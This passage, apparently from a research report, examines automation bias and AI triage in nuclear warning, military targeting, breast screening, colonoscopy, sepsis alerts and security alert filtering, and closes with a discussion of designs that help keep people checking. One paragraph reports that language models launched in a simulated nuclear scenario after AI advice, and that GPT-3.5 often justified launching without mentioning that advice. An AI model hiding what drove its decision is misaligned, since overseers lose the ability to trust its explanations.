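| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |

The thesis summary gives only the percentages and the total, but no other group sizes fit them. With groups this small, the true difference between people with an always-right AI and people with none could be from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but "more than three times as many" is a rough estimate of its size.

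Four correct assessments were weak evidence that the AI was reliable. An AI that was right half the time would get four in a row right 1 time in 16. The AI also used the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so its assessment was not independent evidence. Yet people with the always-right AI raised their own estimates of the danger, which suggests that the AI changed their beliefs as well as their decisions.

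Even so, more than two-thirds of them refused to launch. The experiment also did not record whether those who launched had stopped reading the indicators or had read them and decided that the AI understood them better. With about four seconds per indicator, some may have had little choice but to rely on the summary.

The participants were not officers, and 68% of them reported no significant relevant expertise. The comparison between the groups also rests on a single test scenario. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the result may reflect trust in any adviser with a good record. Nobody who answers a survey believes that a mistake will kill millions of people, so real officers might be more careful. But they might also have used their system for years without seeing it fail, which could make a failure much harder to believe.

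The student also ran the experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With advice from an always-right AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four, while neither launched without advice. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. However, in five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified its decision without mentioning the AI's advice, so an official who asked such a model for its reasons could have missed the advice's influence.

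### Too little trust in AI advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in two experiments that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Many legal scholars had expected the opposite, fearing that automation bias would lead soldiers to approve whatever targets an AI recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), who helped to run the experiments, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

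These experiments are much larger than the nuclear one, and their participants had military experience. They are good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines. But they mainly compared two sources of information, so a soldier who approved almost everything from human officers and slightly less from the AI would show algorithm aversion without checking the information from either. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

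The Australian Army Research Centre reached a similar conclusion from realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. The results suggested that people who work with an AI tool may sometimes give its data no weight, although researchers usually assume they will give it at least some.

People can also give an AI too little weight and still work less hard because of it. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants adjusted their judgments too little in response to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

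This helps explain how the older experiments and the recent military ones can both be right. Black Box Warfare measured how willing people were to act on advice, while Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people noticed a failure. People with a low opinion of a machine can still miss its failures if they have stopped gathering the evidence needed to contradict it. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but still missed what it failed to flag.

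Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in their setting the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people, who should also see its prediction. That makes sense in fact-checking, where researchers can measure how often a confident AI is right, but in missile warning nobody can measure this for real attacks.

#### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Military accidents show that both kinds of error can kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to Patriot's automated tracking and to the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in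 an automated decision aid. Established practice favored the automated settings, which made the accidents more likely.

The Patriot cases are often cited as examples of automation bias, but that explanation blames the operators' trust too much. If an organization normally leaves a weapon on its automated settings, a crew can follow the machine without having any particular opinion of it. The system view fits this better, as it did when American officers followed their checklist in June 1980. Patriot crews also had much less opportunity than those officers to correct a mistake, because bomber crews can be told to stand down but a missile in flight can't be called back.

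In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. On this account, more trust in the machine would have saved the passengers. The crew doubted the system when they should have doubted their own belief that they were under attack.

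### What keeps people checking

#### Experience of failure

In the nuclear experiment, seeing the AI fail once beforehand seemed to remove its influence. People who had seen it fail were almost exactly as likely to launch as people without an AI, although with groups of this size, a difference of about 13 percentage points in either direction could go undetected. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports this, since people kept catching failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. A warning alone seems to have less effect. Skitka's students knew from the start that their aid could be wrong, and most still followed its wrong instructions.

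Showing operators a convincing failure during training is therefore promising, but the nuclear experiment tested this under favorable conditions. The failure and the final test both involved an AI wrongly classifying a calm situation as dangerous, and they came only minutes apart. An officer might need to recognize a different kind of error years after training.

The experiment also had no final scenario in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that people would otherwise have missed. It therefore cannot show whether participants who had seen a failure became more skeptical of the AI or stopped listening to it. Ignoring the AI would be dangerous if its next warning were true.

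Dixon and colleagues give a reason to worry about this. Their students saw many false alarms and became slower to respond to true ones, without getting better at telling the two apart. Training has an advantage because instructors can mix failures with correct warnings and score people on both, without adding errors to the live system.

#### Expertise

Knowing about AI may help a little. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

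People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20% of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who does little better than guessing has a good reason to listen to an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training". Participants also had only that description to go on, so the experiment tested their first impressions of an AI, not what happens after a long run of correct advice.

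In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets changed 14% of their answers, and the public 23%. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this description hardly affected the public. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference to the cadets. The paper concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggests that their military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

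A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%. People who can do a task need less advice, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that participants with perfect practice scores changed fewer answers after AI advice than those who got every practice round wrong. If skill at recognizing aircraft explains much of the difference, Bainbridge's advice to keep people in practice at the work may be more useful than a general course on AI. This explanation would also fit Petrov's case, because he knew what an American attack should look like.

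However, the 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. Practice with a machine that almost always works may even strengthen the habit of not checking.

#### A second person

Many organizations require two people to agree before an important action. Skitka tested whether this helps by assigning 144 students to 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, both members were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the copilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

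Crews missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions, and having a second person did not significantly change either figure. This may be partly because the copilot was also doing arithmetic, since competing work encourages complacency. Two people who both wait for an alert from the same aid can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

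Skitka also varied the training. Crews that learned only that they could check the aid followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average. Crews that learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59, which was significantly fewer. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "verify" on the screen produced a significant improvement by itself. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that crews missed.

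A wrong instruction gives a person something to check, and training can make them more likely to check it. When a triage filter silently drops a real alarm, the person sees nothing to remind them of what they learned.

#### Accountability

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits in airline-style flight scenarios. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

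This does not establish that feeling responsible causes people to check. The researchers found the pattern only when they analyzed the results afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The pattern does fit the behavior of Skitka's students, who made more errors if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility. If an organization announces that the operator will take the blame, the operator may still not feel responsible.

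Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A pilot could therefore sincerely report having checked an instrument that never confirmed the automation's warning. Because operators' own accounts may be wrong, an organization would need to record what they looked at to find out whether they still check a filter.

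## What AI triage has done in hospitals and security teams

In breast screening, AI triage has cut radiologists' workload by almost half without a clear increase in missed cancers. Other uses have less evidence behind them. One widely used sepsis alert performed badly, studies of doctors' own skills have produced conflicting results, and security teams have no easy way to learn which attacks their filters dropped.

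### One radiologist or two

In most European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

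The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists saw the score from the start. If the score was 8 or higher, they read the images first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious spots. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analyzed the first 80,000 women. The AI sorted the examinations very effectively:

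| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at a rate of 50 examinations an hour. They did not measure how long radiologists spent reading, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists used the saved time to read the remaining mammograms more carefully, as the overload view predicts.

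The researchers counted misses by following the women for two years and recording *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The detection figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

| Full trial | With AI triage | Two radiologists, no AI |
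|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in exchange for the saved work, so the AI narrowly passed their test.

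Some of the extra cancers found at screening may never have harmed anyone, because some cancers that have not spread beyond where they began never progress. In the early analysis, there were 60 cancers of this kind in the AI group and 38 in the other group. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

#### Did the radiologists still doubt the AI?

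The early results contain one good sign that the radiologists still doubted the AI. It flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 189, overruling the AI's strongest warning about three times in five. Of the women they recalled, 136 had cancer. The analysis does not report whether any of the other 301 women had cancer, so it cannot show how many of the decisions to overrule the AI were right.

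Lång and colleagues had designed the procedure to make use of a human bias known as the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high risk. They concluded that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the share of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups.

That figure is weak evidence about the other form of automation bias, in which a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the AI gave it a low score. The interval cancers are better evidence, and they are reassuring. But Lång and colleagues warn that people may rely on the AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. The trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and many Swedish regions have since begun using AI in screening.

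#### Taking the radiologist out

In MASAI, a person read every mammogram. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a procedure in which the AI declared low-risk examinations normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. For comparison, the examinations of all 31,301 women were also read twice without AI.

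The AI procedure cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, exceeding the trial's limit. Some of the saved reading time would therefore go into extra tests, and more healthy women would have an anxious wait.

The Swedish figures suggest that if nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have made about two-thirds fewer readings in the AI group and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. At 50 examinations an hour, they spent about 100 hours on these low-scoring examinations for every cancer they found among them. A screening service with too few radiologists might find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere, but a well-staffed one might reasonably keep reading these examinations.

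Results from routine screening are also favorable. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost the same share of women recalled. In Denmark's national program, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and workload fell by a third. Roy, Sossavi and Molière found in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that triage consistently halved the workload, but that replacing the second radiologist with AI might only move the work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

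### What happens when the AI is wrong

If an AI rarely makes mistakes, a trial can have good average results even when people follow most of those mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, studied the effect of mistakes directly. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and for each one they saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

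| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Laboratory experiments with students and flight simulators found the same pattern, but the radiologists were doing a version of their own job.

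The experiment exaggerates the likely effect on patients. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a real screening system makes, and that no patient depended on the answers. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the most experienced group's overall accuracy was about 71%, based on the figures in the table. If only 5% were wrong and people reacted the same way, it would be about 80%, just below the 82% they reached with correct suggestions. A trial that reported only averages would barely show that wrong suggestions still misled the radiologists just as easily.

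People who saw one wrong suggestion in 20 would have less reason to be on guard than those who saw almost one in three, so they could be less accurate on the rare errors.

Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong suggestions, but a triage filter can also fail by not flagging a real problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors, but it is direct evidence that when an AI fails to flag something, trained people can miss what they would otherwise have found.

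The results of MASAI and these experiments are compatible. The AI in MASAI gave high scores to most of the women who had cancer, so its benefits on those examinations could outweigh any harm on the few it scored too low. That tradeoff can be acceptable in screening, where the goal is to find more cancers in total. Missile warning can't be judged by totals in the same way, because a single error that everyone believes could outweigh years of saved work.

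### A sepsis alert that hospitals did not check

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Wong and colleagues did so in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays. As Sánchez summarizes their results, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It would have scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

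An alert should have changed a doctor's mind only slightly. The model's published sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%, which together imply that about 7% of patients had sepsis. An alert therefore raised the chance of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to about 5%. Staff would have received alerts on almost one patient in five.

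Doctors and nurses would have noticed the false alerts, because they saw the patients, but they could not easily have noticed the misses. When the model doesn't raise an alert and a patient develops sepsis, the staff treat the patient, and nothing prompts anyone to record the case as a miss. Sánchez makes the general point that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a whole hospital. Even skeptical staff would have needed someone to collect the data.

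The validation covered one model in one hospital network, so other sepsis models may do much better. But five years later, Sánchez still found few prospective studies of what happened after clinicians began using medical AI.

Stroke alerts have better evidence. In a randomized trial that Sánchez cites, four comprehensive stroke centers introduced software that detects a blocked large artery on a brain scan and alerts the team through a group message. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The messaging may have produced part of that gain, and the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. Still, the task suited triage because the team could confirm the blockage on the scan at once, whereas an Epic alert gave doctors a risk score with nothing comparable to check.

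### Do doctors lose the skill to work alone?

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose skills they no longer practice. The most discussed medical evidence for this *deskilling* comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors measure quality by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

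Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021, after which the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| | Examinations in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
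|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After AI arrived, AI switched off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After AI arrived, AI switched on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was larger than chance would easily explain, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work alone.

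Doctors using AI found growths more often than they did on days without it, but less often than they had before AI was introduced. The last row of the table therefore does not support one expert's reassurance, quoted by the Science Media Centre, that "AI still spots more cancers overall". Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

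Both later detection rates, with and without AI, could also have been lower because the patients were different or the doctors were busier. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the four centers filled the free places with people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking at the bowel, which would have helped to decide between the explanations.

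The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that her main concerns were the missing times and the differences between patients. She also noted that the Polish doctors' detection rate was low by the standards of the United States, where the target is 35%. She thought nobody could judge whether earlier trials had overstated the benefits without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

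The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination in Poland also hardly changed. Deskilling may first lead doctors to miss small growths that are easy to overlook, but this result makes harm to patients less certain.

A newer Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

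| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When the researchers accounted for differences between patients, those doctors were not clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

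This design is stronger than the Polish study's because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. But the data for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors each performed fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed. AI also did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may have had little reason to start relying on it.

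The two studies leave deskilling a real but unproven possibility. The Polish study covered only about the first three months after AI arrived. The Norwegian trial followed its inexperienced doctors for about two years on average, but they each performed only about 90 examinations with AI. Neither study could test Bainbridge's concern about successors who never learn to work without the machine.

### Security alerts

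In a security operations center, programs on laptops, servers and network equipment record activity. Detection rules search those records and raise an alert when something matches. Other software groups related alerts, and junior analysts decide which to close and which to pass to a senior investigator. AI can be used at any of these stages, so two products sold for "AI triage" may do quite different things.

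Systems such as AACT, which close some alerts by themselves, resemble the Spanish screening procedure. Language-model agents do more of an analyst's work. They read the alert, search the records for related activity, look up addresses and files, and write a verdict with reasons. If the analyst still decides, the situation is closer to the one Dratsch and colleagues tested.

The security center described near the beginning had about 2 to 13 real attacks a day among its alerts. If its filter suppressed 2% of those attacks, the usual limit in live use, it would drop one about every three weeks at 2 attacks a day, or about every four days at 13.

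One attack often sets off several alerts, so a filter can drop a real alert without missing the attack. An intruder who steals a password, copies files and installs software may set off three alerts, and the attack goes unnoticed only if the filter drops all of them. If the filter dropped 2% of real alerts and its errors were independent, it would miss about 8 in a million such attacks. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that has learned to treat a certain administrator's account as harmless could close all three alerts for that reason.

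#### Judging a written verdict

A language model's verdict is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but an analyst who wants to check a written explanation may have to repeat much of the investigation.

Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases with a language model available. For half of the doctors, the model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much the training helped.

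In another trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. The doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors gained little from it because some asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

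Doctors accepted bad advice in the first trial and may have rejected good advice in the second. Security analysts face a similar task when they read an AI's verdict, but they can often run another search before they decide, whereas these doctors could not examine a patient. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which should make their advice better on average but may also make their remaining errors more persuasive.

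#### AI also adds to the queue

AI is increasing the work that triage is supposed to reduce. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become very good at finding flaws.

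Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or roughly 1,400 of the 100,000. That share has stayed about the same while the total has roughly doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. A security team therefore can't ignore the extra flaws. It has to find twice as many dangerous ones among twice as many flaws, which gives it a good reason to use AI to sort them.

### Finding out what a filter dropped

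Teams have little incentive to check suppressed alarms. They installed the filter to save time, checking uses up some of the time saved, and almost every check finds nothing. Where a rule contains an exception, there may be no alarm on record to check. A manager who does find a missed attack also uncovers a failure that nobody was asking about.

A cancer missed in breast screening usually grows until someone diagnoses it. Researchers can then use cancer registries to match the diagnosis to earlier mammograms, as the MASAI team did, and radiologists can re-examine the images. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss program. In 37 cases (31%), the mammogram had visible signs of cancer. The other 82 had none, so a more careful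 reader would probably not have found those cancers.

An intruder tries to stay hidden, so a security team may never learn of an attack that its filter dropped. The team can have analysts investigate a random sample of the dropped alerts, but the sample has to be very large. Suppose a center receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and its filter drops 90,000. If the filter drops 2% of the real alerts, it misses one every five days, or 1 in 450,000 dropped alerts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for missile warning, analysts would have to examine 1.35 million dropped alerts and find no attack to be 95% confident that the filter drops no more than 2% of real alerts. At a minute each, that is about 11 years of work for one person.

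The team can do better by sampling unevenly. Suppose 1,000 of the 90,000 dropped alerts were close calls, which the filter almost let through. Analysts could check 200 of those and 100 of the other 89,000. Each close call they check represents 5 alerts, and each of the others represents 890. If they find one real attack among the close calls, they estimate that the filter dropped about five such attacks that day. This uses their time well if most misses are close calls, but it works poorly for errors the filter makes with high confidence, such as confusing a sunlit cloud with a missile because it never learned to tell them apart.

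Testing the filter with planted attacks takes less work. Colleagues carry out harmless imitations of real attacks, and the team counts how many of the resulting alerts reach an analyst. If alerts from all of 150 varied imitations reach an analyst, the team can be 95% confident that the filter drops fewer than 2% of attacks like them. The test doesn't cover kinds of attack that the colleagues did not think of, so the team still needs some random checks.

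A team can also run the filter for a few weeks without letting it drop any alerts, so that analysts still handle them all. The Spanish screening trial did much the same when radiologists read the mammograms that the AI had cleared. The team can then count the real attacks that the filter would have suppressed. The count includes only attacks that the analysts recognize, which is a serious limitation if the filter learned from the same analysts' decisions, because both may overlook the same attacks.

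Whoever checks the dropped alarms should not know that the filter dropped them. An analyst who opens a folder labeled "closed by AI" expects to find nothing, and both the prevalence effect and automation bias make the analyst more likely to miss any real threats in it. Mixing the sample of dropped alarms into the ordinary queue without a label avoids this, and the team only has to investigate a few more alerts a day.

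## Should an AI preserve friction, and what does friction cost?

An organization that samples the alarms its filter dropped learns about the filter's mistakes afterwards. Productive friction is meant to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. The friction helps only if the extra time or effort brings new evidence or makes someone think harder.

On June 3, 1980, comparing the display with the sensor data was useful friction because it exposed NORAD's false alarm. The later threat assessment conference produced no new evidence.

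Whether to wait also depends on the harm a delay could do. Suppose an alarm has sounded and people will act on it unless something changes their minds. Write *P* for the chance that the attack is real, *e* for the chance that a delay would expose the alarm if it is false, *F* for the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *D* for the extra harm from responding late to a real attack. The delay is worthwhile when

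(1 − *P*) × *e* × *F* > *P* × *D*

If the delay cannot expose a false alarm, *e* is zero and waiting is never worthwhile. If the chance of a real attack is 1% and the delay would expose half of all false alarms, waiting is worthwhile unless a late response is at least about 50 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. If the chance of a real attack is 50%, as Petrov estimated, the same delay is worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm is more than twice as harmful as a late response.

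A pause does not reliably make people think. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an earlier experiment in which people searching for rare targets had to wait before answering. They still missed more targets when targets were rare. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not looked at, but this did not make their searches more thorough.

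### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts people before they can accept a machine's answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs online and analyzed the answers of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

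In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them answer first and then revise, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
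| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, without lowering their overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people without AI still did far better than people using any of the designs. The three forcing designs performed about equally, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

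Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who trusted the AI more, or liked their version of it better, also tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a company lets users choose their favorite design, those users may therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that the benefit of judging before seeing an AI's answer can disappear as soon as people see it. They asked 150 people in Spain to assess a defendant's guilt from witness statements in three cases. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

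The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgment. Only 43% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Of these 74 people, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose the middle option, a medium probability of guilt.

Judging first produced a useful independent opinion, but the AI's verdict then weakened it. An organization could preserve that first opinion by recording it and passing it on with the final one. A commander who received both would know if an officer had doubted a warning before reading the AI's score.

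Newer studies give less support for having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer.

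As the AI deteriorated, participants' final accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last ten recordings, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The initial judgments did not get worse during the experiment, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI.

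The experiment was small and nearly half the participants had no professional experience, so the 13-point difference in the last block may not carry over to experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that doctors who regularly make their own judgment first may keep their diagnostic skills, although each diagnosis takes longer. That would address Bainbridge's concern about deskilling, even if judging first caught no extra errors right away.

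Asking people questions about the AI's work has not clearly helped either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI-generated plan and draft, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

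People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but no group accepted significantly fewer than the people who got no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the drafts accurately than those who got no questions. Participants rated the questions about changes as more helpful, although the group that got them accepted faulty drafts most often.

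*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. A forcing design that worked with pictures of meals may therefore not work in missile warning.

### Showing the evidence and the disagreement

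A display can also put the raw data next to the AI's score, but the heart-sound experiment shows that this is not enough by itself. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and see two pictures of the sound. In the last ten recordings, the pictures did not belong to the sounds, and the AI was wrong every time. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

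Checking the AI in that experiment meant redoing the whole diagnosis. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The NORAD officers had an easier check because they could notice, without analyzing infrared images themselves, that one display showed 200 missiles and another showed none.

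The most useful information to show beside a missile-warning score may therefore be any disagreement between the sensors. SAC's later instruction made comparing raw and processed data routine, and software could display the result automatically. The display should also show what each sensor can detect. In 1983, for instance, it could have shown Petrov that the radars would not be able to detect missiles from Montana for about another ten minutes.

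Jack Higgins's article *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) similarly recommends that leaders always have independent sources to check an AI against. It also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and keeping the warning system able to work without AI. Several algorithms are a weaker safeguard than several sensors, because the algorithms may all read the same faulty signal.

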